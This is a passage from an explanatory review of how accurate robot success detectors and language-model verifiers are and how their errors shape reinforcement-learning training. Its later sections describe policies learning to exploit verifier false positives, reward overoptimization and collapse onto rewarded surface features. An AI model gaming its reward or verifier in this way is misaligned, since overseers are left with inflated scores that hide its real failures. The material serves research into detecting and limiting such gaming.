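The four GPT and Claude models received only four frames from one camera, while *RoboJev* received ten plus the last frame from any other camera, so the table isn't a fair ranking. The GPT and Claude models still lost 14 to 18 points on the unseen-laboratory episodes, even though they had no fine-tuning on ArmnetBench. Those episodes are harder to judge, which helps explain *RoboJev*'s 17-point drop.

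Comparing the fine-tuned model with its starting model shows overfitting. Fine-tuning gained 7 points on the SO-101 episodes and lost about 1 point elsewhere, which could be chance. The gain shrank on new tasks, even with the SO-101 arm. On 80 test episodes of two tasks absent from the robot-specific training, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg, the two models differed by one episode. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than both on these episodes, with 96.3%.

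A badly placed threshold may explain a small part of the drop. On the unseen laboratories, *RoboJev*'s probabilities were often too low, so a threshold of 0.5 rejected some successes. If the scores of successes and of failures followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.890 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 81% at the best threshold. *RoboJev* therefore lost perhaps 3 points to its threshold and the rest to difficulty in telling successes from failures. By the same calculation, Robometer-4B could have reached about 74% on those episodes instead of 59.8%, because it ranked them fairly well but its threshold was badly placed.

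Chen's third test used 200 public videos from hobbyists and small laboratories. One person labelled the videos and found 65 too ambiguous to score. *RoboJev* was right on 126 of the other 135, or 93.3%. Its accuracy on all 200 could be anything from 63% to 95.5%, depending on how many of the 65 it got right.

### Thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

*FailBench* avoids the problem of developers testing detectors on their own data. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections, kept 12 with real robots and two with simulated ones, and ran every detector on all 14. The benchmark has 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, labeled by the people or simulators that produced the recordings.

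The evaluation covered six general-purpose models, two models trained for general robot work, and five built specifically to judge robot attempts. The overall figure is the unweighted average across the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures.

| Detector | Type | Overall balanced accuracy | Best single source | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
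| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Specialist | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Specialist | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot-trained | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Specialist | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
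| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot-trained | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Specialist | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Specialist | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Gemini 3 Flash is a 2025 model, so current models may score higher than its 0.77. But in Chen's results, neither GPT-6 Astra nor any of the other newer models reached 80% on the unseen laboratories, which suggests that newer models have not solved the problem. Combining detectors helped little. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78 overall and 0.55 on assembly.

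### Natural, staged and manufactured failures

Navasardyan and colleagues sort their sources by how the failures arose. In organic sources, the robot or a person steering it failed while trying to succeed. In planned sources, someone made the mistake on purpose or scripted it. In synthetic sources, researchers derived the failure from quality scores or created it after the recording, for example by reversing part of a successful movement. One source has no documented origin. Averaging their published per-source scores within each origin gives the following results.

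| Origin of failures | Sources scored | Mean of 13 detectors | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 8 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Planned | 2 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Undocumented | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Organic failures look hardest, as one would expect if people stage obvious mistakes, but the evidence is weak because there are only two planned and two synthetic sources. The two planned sources average 0.61 and 0.72, a larger gap than the one between the planned and organic means. Leaving out the assembly source raises the organic mean to 0.62. The origins also differ in robot, camera and task, and any of these could produce gaps of this size.

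The evidence that accuracy depends on the test episodes is better for specialized detectors trained on one way of producing failures. Guardian's developers released two of the 14 sources. On one, where the failures are altered versions of successful household recordings, Guardian scored 0.85, matching its published result, while the model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.56. On the other, which contains natural failures by a policy, Guardian scored 0.74 and its starting model 0.58. Over eleven of the other sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and its starting model 0.64. Fine-tuning therefore improved its scores on its developers' episodes, but the improvement did not carry over to the other sources.

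All five specialists scored below the general models they started from, though Guardian and FailSense did so by less than half a point overall. RoboReward-8B scored 6 points lower and ViFailback-8B 9 points lower. On the *FailBench* episodes drawn from its own developers' test set, RoboReward-8B only tied with its starting model at 0.71, although it had ranked first on that test set. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues trained it to give progress scores, while *FailBench* requires a yes-or-no answer.

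Chen's *RoboJev* suggests a partial remedy, which is to penalize the model during training for drifting from the starting model's answers on some of the data. AUROC on the unseen laboratories was 0.847 without the penalty and 0.890 with it, close to the starting model's 0.900. Each version was trained only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Some published scores had hidden how weak the specialist detectors were. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the episodes were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. Navasardyan and colleagues applied the model's measured error rates to that mix of episodes and got an accuracy of 81.1%.

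### Contact

The assembly episodes come from people steering a robot arm through tasks on a standard board of pegs, gears and connectors. No detector scored above 0.60 on them, and eight of the thirteen scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but with 64 failures and 60 successes, the uncertainty range for its score is about 0.51 to 0.69, so it may have been little better than guessing.

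Navasardyan and colleagues think that detectors do well when an object visibly moves to the right or wrong place, and badly when the outcome depends on whether two things touched. This spectrum effect is plausible, but they inferred it from reading a small share of the errors without a fixed protocol, and they did not label the episodes by the evidence each one requires. They present it as a finding in the abstract, but state in the appendix that it has no statistical support. Another possible cause of the errors is that the assembly episodes are short segments, such as "align" or "approach", for which it may be unclear what counts as success.

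In Liang and colleagues' results for one type of robot, *Robometer*'s F1 was 0.94 for moving a banana and 0.58 for folding a towel. Each task had only about 14 attempts, but because the detector and robot were the same, the gap is more likely due to differences in the tasks and their failures than to differences in equipment. Liang and colleagues also note that their model cannot detect contact forces or the firmness of a grip until they have a visible effect.

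The robot's own sensors might fill that gap, but its own report of success is unreliable. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines 500 simulated episodes per task in which the robot had reported success, and finds that 47.6% of object transfers and 31.8% of insertions had actually failed. Four *FailBench* sources include recordings of force or sound, but the benchmark gives detectors only images and the instruction, so it doesn't measure how much those signals would help.

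### Do detectors lean toward "success"?

Navasardyan and colleagues report a systematic bias toward judging episodes successful when the evidence is ambiguous. They read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest detector whose reasoning they could see, and found that it accepted episodes despite doubts noted in that reasoning. It accepted an episode in which a toy was left at the mouth of a drawer, although its reasoning never resolved whether the toy was inside or only at the edge. In another episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma described the apple as being in the bowl.

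These are real mistakes, but reading wrongly accepted episodes can't show that wrong acceptances are more common than wrong rejections. The paper's table of how often pairs of detectors make the same mistakes allows a rough count. RoboFAC-7B rejects nearly everything, so almost all of its roughly 980 errors are rejected successes, and any error another detector shares with it is almost certainly one too. The published overlap is the number of errors two detectors share divided by the number made by either or both. RoboFAC-7B's overlap with Gemma is 0.28, which works out to about 330 of Gemma's roughly 510 errors. Its overlap with Gemini 3 Flash is 0.11, which works out to about 155 of Gemini's roughly 590.

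| Detector | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 67% | 85% |

On these estimates, Gemini leans toward reporting success. Gemma makes most of its errors by reporting failure, even though its reasoning had suggested a lean toward success. On a separate set of 30 staged kitchen failures, Gemini rejected 40% and Gemma 73%, which fits this pattern. The estimates use rounded figures and could be off by a few points, but not by enough to reverse the pattern.

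The two models have almost the same balanced accuracy but would give very different rewards. If a policy succeeded in 10% of episodes, about 21% of the episodes Gemini accepted would be real successes, compared with 33% for Gemma.

### Camera, labels and selection

The gaps between sources in *FailBench* reflect spectrum effects, but also differences in the camera, the definition of success and the way researchers chose the episodes. Navasardyan and colleagues isolated the effect of the picture by changing it while keeping the episodes and the detector the same. They had Gemini 3 Flash mark the region of the image that would show whether the episode succeeded, then judge the episode again with fixed camera views cropped to that region.

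Cropping raised average balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts and spoiling 160. The gain was 11 points on a simulated source with a wide view of the scene, but only 2 on assembly. Framing therefore caused some of the difficulty of the simulated source, while assembly seems to be hard mostly for other reasons. The viewing angle can also mislead. In one episode, a gripper appeared in one camera view to be holding grapes, but two other views showed the grapes still on the table. The detector accepted the episode despite having all three views.

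Definitions of success vary a lot between sources. In one, an episode counts as failed if any frame shows an anomaly, which could include a mistake that the robot then corrected. In another, every attempt the operator rated from 2 to 9 counts as a success. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on a source where 61 of the 67 failures were attempts that ran out of time, and an unfinished task is probably easier to recognise than a slightly misplaced part.

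The episode selection in *FailBench* tends to make the benchmark easier. Navasardyan and colleagues left out attempts rated "suboptimal" in one source, "partial progress" in another and "near completion" in a third. They also inspected about a quarter of the benchmark and replaced examples whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. Both decisions make the labels more trustworthy but remove borderline episodes. The German antibody researchers removed borderline cases deliberately, to show how much this raises measured accuracy. The detectors tested in *FailBench* would probably score lower on all the episodes a policy produces, including the borderline ones, than they did on the benchmark.

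The clearest sign that selection matters comes from comparing *FailBench* with Chen's tests, which both use episodes from ArmnetBench and from Liang and colleagues. In *FailBench*, the ArmnetBench episodes were slightly harder, with an average score of 0.60 against 0.63 for those from Liang and colleagues. In Chen's tests, the ArmnetBench episodes were much easier, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on them and 78% on the others. *FailBench* used only attempts by the most successful ArmnetBench policy, while Chen used all seven policies. A strong policy's failures are more likely to be near-misses, whereas a weak policy may never reach the object. That would be a spectrum effect, and it would matter in training, where the policy improves. But this explanation is a guess, because the two studies tested different detectors and gave them different frames. Testing it would require running one detector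 on both selections.

### Trading one error for the other

*VLAW* (2026), a method for training robots partly on generated video, uses a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B model to pick out successful episodes. The model accepted too many failures when asked for a plain yes or no, so the developers required the probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8. To measure the benefits and drawbacks of this stricter threshold, they compared the two rules on 40 episodes that they had labelled by hand.

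| | Plain yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 45% |
| Specificity | 56% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62% | 67% |
| Accepted episodes that truly succeeded | 65% | 83% |

The stricter rule removed six of the eight false acceptances, but also five true ones. That suits *VLAW*, which generates 500 episodes per task and still has enough successes after discarding more than half of them. It would suit a robot less well if attempts were slow and successes rare.

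The specificity estimate of 89% is rough because it rests on 18 failures, which are compatible with a true value anywhere from 67% to 97%. The 83% in the last row also depends on the success rate in this sample, where more than half of the episodes succeeded. If the policy succeeded 10% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, only 31% of accepted episodes would be real successes. The plain yes-or-no rule would do worse, at 15%.

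### Judging generated video

Robot time is expensive, so some researchers now train a video model to predict what the cameras would see if the robot made a given series of movements. The policy practises inside the generated video, and a detector judges the result. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) uses a detector called a world judge, which scores each generated episode against the instruction. The paper describes the resulting rewards as closely aligned with human judgment.

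Agreement with a person is less reassuring here than it is for real video. If the video model wrongly shows a peg sliding into its hole, a person and a detector will both see a success. Wan and colleagues use the term "outcome preservation" for the missing requirement, which is that the generated episode should end the way the real one would have. Let $q$ be the share of real failures that the video model turns into apparent successes. If the detector judges generated video as well as it judges real video, then the share of real failures it accepts is

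$$q\,\text{Se} + (1-q)(1-\text{Sp})$$

*VLAW* reports the figures needed to estimate $q$, based on 50 short clips of a robot handling objects, made by replaying recorded movements in the video model. The real robot failed in 20 of them. A video model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations turned 11 of those 20 failures into successes. After further training on the policy's own attempts, including its failures, the number fell to 1. At the sensitivity and specificity of the 0.8 rule, the detector would accept about 30% of real failures using the first video model and about 13% using the second, compared with 11% on real video. These figures are rough because short clips are not whole episodes, but they show that a video model that turns failures into successes can cause more false acceptances than the detector's own errors.

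The assumption that a detector judges generated video as well as real video also needs checking. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, the team behind WorldGym, another video-based simulator, measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on labelled episodes from a robot policy called RT-1, then used GPT-4o to judge generated episodes. In *FailBench*, GPT-4o scored 0.63 on a source made up mostly of RT-1 policies running in an ordinary physics simulator. The prompts and episodes differ, so the change of medium may not be the cause, but GPT-4o clearly did not reach the same accuracy on that source.

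## How do detector errors affect training, and how does training change the errors?

A detector's mistakes can slow a policy's training, limit what the policy achieves, or undo its progress. The outcome depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because their answers are easy to check. Researchers can run a program against its tests or compare a sum with the right answer, then add a chosen amount of error to the verdicts. In these experiments, the policy is the language model, an episode is one written answer, and the detector is called a verifier.

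### Random errors and Youden's J

An error is random if, given the true outcome, it depends on nothing that the policy can influence. A detector with only random errors keeps the same sensitivity and specificity however the policy changes. The average reward per episode is then

$$R = \text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi) = (1-\text{Sp}) + J\pi$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's true success rate and $J$ is Youden's J. The term $1-\text{Sp}$ is a constant, so it has no bearing on which behaviour earns more. Any adjustment that raises true success by one percentage point raises the average reward by $J$ points. Training on the detector therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as training on the truth, but with $J$ times the force. The invented detector from the two-by-two table, with a J of 0.85, loses 15% of the signal. At zero there is nothing left to learn from, and below zero training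 makes the policy worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on such verdicts. The model writes several answers to each problem. GRPO takes the reward of each answer, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the simplest version of their analysis, the success rate on a problem changes over training time $t$ as

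$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma = \sqrt{R(1-R)}$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign determines whether the policy improves. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect only the speed of learning as long as $J$ is positive. Training then eventually leads to 100% success, provided the model solves the problem at least occasionally at the start.

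They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Under their equation, this holds only when the success rate is near 50%, because detector errors also change $\sigma$. For example, a detector that wrongly rejects 25% of successes and wrongly accepts 25% of failures has a J of 0.5. With this detector, learning runs at about a third of its error-free speed when the success rate is 10%. At a 99% success rate it runs at about a ninth, so the last few percentage points of improvement can take a very long time.

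If the errors are random and a developer knows their rates, the developer can remove the bias by correcting the reward. The corrected reward $(r - (1-\text{Sp}))/J$ averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures, as a perfect detector's verdicts would. *Noise-corrected GRPO* describes a method of this kind, which estimates the error rates and then corrects the learning signal. Dividing by a small J also magnifies the random scatter in the reward, so the correction is least helpful for the worst detectors.

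### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. They ran each answer against its problem's tests and flipped the verdict at random, at rates they chose. For each setting, they did five training runs of 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems. They measured success with true verdicts on 594 other problems, of which the model solved 12.8% before training.

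| J | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes wrongly rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the model improved at every positive value of J, barely changed at zero, and lost nearly all its ability just below zero. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether detector errors affect final performance or only the speed of learning, because the runs with errors were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up.

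*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* directly tests that question on two smaller models solving school arithmetic problems. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the general name for this kind of training.) The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more answers per problem. This counts against "rate, not fate", but it is not decisive because, in the equation above, more training steps should close the gap, whereas more answers only reduce the noise in the average.

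The second major experiment, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short programming problems. For each problem, the researchers used a chosen probability to decide whether to reverse every test result for all 16 answers together. They ran each setting three to six times. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, with a small penalty for badly formatted answers. The model scored 0.487 before training.

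| Blocks flipped | J | Score late in training | Difference from no errors, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Flipping 20% of the blocks caused almost no loss on average, although the interval allows a loss of nearly three points. Plesner and colleagues explain the small loss by noting that reversing every verdict in a group exactly reverses the score that GRPO gives each answer. The average score is therefore the error-free score multiplied by J, which equals $1-2p$, where $p$ is the share of blocks flipped.

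Flipping 10% of answers individually seemed to do more harm than flipping 10% of the blocks, even though J is the same in both cases. The best score during training averaged 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with block flips and 0.900 with no errors, though only two runs used individual flips. Individual flips change how the answers in a group rank against one another, and dividing by the standard deviation then distorts the result in a way that J doesn't capture.

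Other results fit the theory less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, one model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

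Gupta and Joshi also describe a model that gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Researchers disagree about the cause of the gain. The training algorithm may have amplified habits that the model already had, or the model may have memorised part of the benchmark. Other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards, so the gain probably had more to do with that model than with the rewards.

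### Do false positives cost more?

Two settings in the table from Rad and colleagues have the same J of 0.3. The model solved 16.0% of problems when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. They conclude that false positives are more dangerous, and connect the gap to a result about late training: the failure rate shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if there are no false negatives, but only $1/t$ if there are some. By that result, the failure rate should shrink faster with the detector that makes only false positives, yet the model trained with that detector did worse.

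Their equation can also explain the gap in another way. At equal J, learning speed is inversely proportional to $\sigma$. When the policy succeeds 13% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.19 for the detector with only false negatives and 0.44 for the one with only false positives, so the policy learns 2.3 times as fast from the former. It gets few rewards from that detector, but all of them are for real successes. At 87% success, the policy learns faster from the detector with only false positives, because rejections are then rare and informative. False positives should therefore slow learning more while the policy mostly fails, and false negatives should slow it more once the policy mostly succeeds. The models in this experiment never exceeded 21% success on average, so it could show only the early part of this pattern.

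Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations from 5% to 50%, but they caution that this sweep can't show which kind of error is worse for training. For each problem, they randomly decided whether to turn all passes into fails and, separately, whether to turn all fails into passes. If they made only one of these changes, every answer got the same verdict and GRPO had nothing to compare. If they made both, every verdict was reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the chance of each outcome the same, apart from a negligible effect of the formatting penalty. In the ten mirrored pairs of settings, the runs with more false positives average 0.881 and those with more false negatives average 0.887, a difference that by this argument must be due to chance.

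Gupta and Joshi list Plesner and colleagues among those advising developers to prioritize precision (positive predictive value). The sweep doesn't support that advice, and the paper itself now says so. For random errors, the claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives rests mainly on a 1.4-point gap in one experiment. A better reason to worry about false positives is that a policy can learn to produce them.

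### When the policy can influence the errors

A trained detector normally returns the same verdict every time it gets the same video, and its wrong acceptances have causes. Some of those causes, such as where the arm comes to rest, are under the policy's control. Sensitivity and specificity can then move as the policy changes, and a small adjustment alters the average reward by about

$$\Delta R \approx J\,\Delta\pi + \pi\,\Delta\text{Se} - (1-\pi)\,\Delta\text{Sp}$$

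The policy can increase its reward by succeeding more often, by succeeding in ways that the detector accepts more readily, or by failing in ways that the detector accepts more readily. The developer wants only the first. For a policy that fails 80% of the time, trained on a detector with a J of 0.84, a one-point drop in specificity increases reward by 0.80 points and a one-point rise in true success increases it by 0.84, so training favors true success only slightly.

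How far this goes depends on how hard the algorithm optimises. Many training methods include a penalty for straying from the initial policy and maximise

$$E_{p}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $p$ is the new policy's probability distribution over episodes and $p_0$ is the initial one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty (not the detector's threshold, as it was earlier). Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, a different team from the one that trained the timing-belt policy, use the known solution to this problem to predict what robot training will do. The best new policy gives each episode $\tau$ the probability

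$$p_\beta(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 or 0, this multiplies every accepted episode by the same weight $w = e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves rejected ones alone, before rescaling. A weaker penalty means a larger weight.

### A worked example

Here is an invented policy and detector, before and after reweighting with $w = 20$, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.33. The detector's verdict on each episode does not change.

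| Kind of episode | Share before training | Accepted before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 90% | 68.1% |
| Obvious failure | 70% | 1% | 15.7% |
| Near-miss failure | 10% | 40% | 16.2% |

Out of 1,000 initial episodes, the detector accepts 180 successes, 7 obvious failures and 40 near-misses. It rejects 20 successes, 693 obvious failures and 60 near-misses, so its specificity is 753 / 800, or 94.1%. Reweighting multiplies the accepted counts by 20, to 3,600, 140 and 800, and leaves the 773 rejected episodes unchanged. The true success rate is then 3,620 / 5,313, or 68.1%, and sensitivity is 3,600 / 3,620, or 99.4%. Specificity falls to 753 / 1,693, or 44.5%, although the detector and its verdict on each episode are the same as before.

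The growth in near-misses from an eighth of the failures to half explains only part of the drop in specificity. Measuring specificity for each kind of failure before training, then applying the mixture formula for spectrum effects to the new mix, gives an estimate of 79%. This is too high because training also selects among failures of the same kind. The near-misses that remain are mostly ones the detector accepts, so its acceptance rate for near-misses rises from 40% to 93%.

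Reweighting changes sensitivity and specificity but not the predictive values. It multiplies all accepted episodes by the same number, so the proportion that truly succeeded stays the same. That proportion was 79.3% both before training (180 of 227) and afterwards (3,600 of 4,540). The proportion of rejected episodes that truly succeeded also stays at 2.6%. When only prevalence changes, by contrast, the predictive values change while sensitivity and specificity stay fixed.

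A ceiling on success follows. Let $V$ be the positive predictive value, $U$ the share of rejected episodes that truly succeeded, and $A$ the share of initial episodes accepted. After reweighting, the true success rate is

$$\pi_w = A_w V + (1-A_w)\,U \qquad\text{with}\qquad A_w = \frac{wA}{wA + 1 - A}$$

This is a weighted average of $V$ and $U$, and $V$ is larger than $U$ whenever $J$ is positive. True success can approach $V$ as the weight on $V$ grows, but can't exceed it.

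| Weight on accepted episodes | True success | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 20.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 48.2% | 97.8% | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 68.1% | 99.4% | 44.5% | 85.5% |
| 100 | 76.8% | 99.9% | 13.8% | 96.7% |
| Limit | 79.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

By the end of training, the detector accepts everything, including the fifth of attempts that fail. As the weight $1/\beta$ increases, true success grows at the rate $\pi(1-\pi)J$. But J falls from 0.84 at the start to 0.44 at a weight of 20 and then towards zero, so J measured before training gives only the initial growth rate.

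A policy that starts out weak has a low ceiling on its true success rate. With the detector from the first two-by-two table, a policy that starts at 1% true success could never exceed 15.4% under exact reweighting. Training the policy on human demonstrations first would raise this ceiling, as would a stricter detector threshold like the one in *VLAW*.

Random errors have no such ceiling. Suppose the detector accepts any near-miss with 40% probability, independently each time. Every near-miss's average reward is then 0.4, so reweighting multiplies its probability by $20^{0.4}$, or 3.3. The factor is 14.8 for successes and 1.03 for obvious failures. If the errors are strictly random, all failures have the same 5.9% chance of acceptance.

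| Nature of the errors | True success at $\beta$ = 0.33 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Limit of true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for each episode | 68.1% | 99.4% | 44.5% | 79.3% |
| Random within each kind | 73.8% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Random among all failures | 75.7% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 100% |
| No errors | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a validation study of the initial policy, the first three of the four detectors have the same sensitivity, specificity and J, but under strong optimisation one of them leaves the policy failing a fifth of the time. The bottom two rows also show that a penalty for straying qualifies "rate, not fate", because at a fixed $\beta$ even strictly random errors leave a permanent gap. Rad and colleagues found the same when they added such a penalty to their equation.

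### What the formula leaves out

A real detector probably falls between the top two rows. Its output for a given recording is fixed, but a robot can't reproduce a recording exactly. If a reflection from a window caused a wrong acceptance, the policy can't recreate the reflection, so the error is effectively random in training. But the policy can repeat an error caused by the gripper's final position, because it controls that position.

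The formula also assumes that the policy can choose whole episodes. The policy chooses only movements, and the outcome depends partly on chance, so it can't select only the attempts in which a part happened to slip into place. Training may also stop well short of the optimum or use no penalty.

Most importantly, reweighting only redistributes probability among behaviours the initial policy already produced. Real training adjusts a neural network, where one change affects many behaviours at once and can produce new ones. *CriticHack* therefore treats the formula as a first-order description of ordinary fine-tuning. New behaviour can raise performance above the ceiling if the policy learns a more reliable way to succeed. It can also make the policy perform far worse than the formula allows, as the next experiment shows.

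### Experiments with errors the policy can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added known faults to an otherwise perfect verifier and used it to train two language models to add and subtract several decimal numbers. Training with the fault-free verifier raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

One faulty verifier also accepted wrong answers within a set margin of the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. From then on, almost every answer earned the reward, and true success levelled off below the level reached with a clean verifier. The worked example shows a similar failure, but Egashira and colleagues measured this one in a real training run.

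They then halved the margin so that the verifier accepted wrong answers on only one side of the truth. This verifier made strictly fewer errors and had a higher J at the start, but training on it went worse, especially for one of the models. A likely reason is that a one-sided margin rewards consistent overestimates or underestimates, while a symmetric one keeps the answers centred on the truth.

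Other faulty verifiers accepted any answer with a particular surface feature. Success levelled off if that feature tended to accompany sound working, and collapsed if it tended to accompany bad working. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64.3% for one harmless-looking feature and 0.6% for a damaging one, compared with 85.6% for the clean verifier. Egashira and colleagues summarise the tendency as "conditional advantage", the average score a perfect verifier would give answers with the feature, relative to other answers to the same problem. Features with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, but died out before they could do harm if they were rare.

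The reweighting formula fails to predict the collapse. That verifier accepted every correct answer, so exact reweighting could only have increased the share of correct answers, but training cut that share from about 20% to almost zero. The models adopted a whole style of answering that went with the feature, rather than just adding the feature to otherwise unchanged answers, and they were bad at arithmetic when they answered in that style.

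False negatives were much less harmful than false positives, even when they were systematic. In one case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Both models found ways around the rule and then improved, though later than usual. Training rewards a policy for avoiding wrongful rejection and for finding wrongful acceptance, so it tends to reduce false negatives and increase false positives. One exception would be a verifier that rejected every answer in some subject, which would leave the policy nothing to learn from there.

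### Reward overoptimization

Exact reweighting can reverse progress when the detector gives a graded score, but can only halt it when the verdict is yes or no. Suppose 20% of the initial episodes are successes scoring 0.8, 1% are failures scoring 1.0, and the rest are failures scoring zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. As the penalty weakens, the true success rate rises from 20% to a peak of 83.5% at a $\beta$ of about 0.17. It then falls to 50% at about 0.07 and eventually to zero, because the failures scoring 1.0 displace all other episodes. The average score rises throughout.

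Researchers call this pattern reward overoptimization, and they usually recognise it when true quality declines while the learned reward keeps increasing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). *CriticHack* places this decline at the strong end of a continuum of optimisation strength. Under weak optimisation, any kind of episode whose average reward is above the overall average becomes more common, so some failures can multiply alongside successes. In the worked example, near-misses earn 0.40 against an average of 0.227, and they grow from 10% to 16% of episodes while true success more than triples. Under strong optimisation, the outcome depends on which episodes have the very highest scores. A developer who watches only for falling success would miss the failures that multiply under weak optimisation.

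Plesner and colleagues may have observed overoptimization when they replaced the program tests with language models that predicted the test results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. The researchers do not claim that the model exploited the smaller judge, because they ran each judge only once and measured rewards and scores on different problems.

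### Better policies make subtler mistakes

Specificity can also fall without any exploitation. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model had given at least one wrong answer to each problem in the comparison, so the gap isn't just due to the strong model failing on different problems. Correct answers from stronger models were slightly easier to recognise, but this did little to compensate. Even with perfect sensitivity, a specificity of 17% gives a J of only 0.17.

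The weaker models' wrong answers more often contained surface errors such as self-contradictions. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the whole answer looked right. This is a large spectrum effect between policies. It makes it more plausible that robot failures also become harder to detect as a policy improves, which was one possible explanation for the conflicting results on ArmnetBench.

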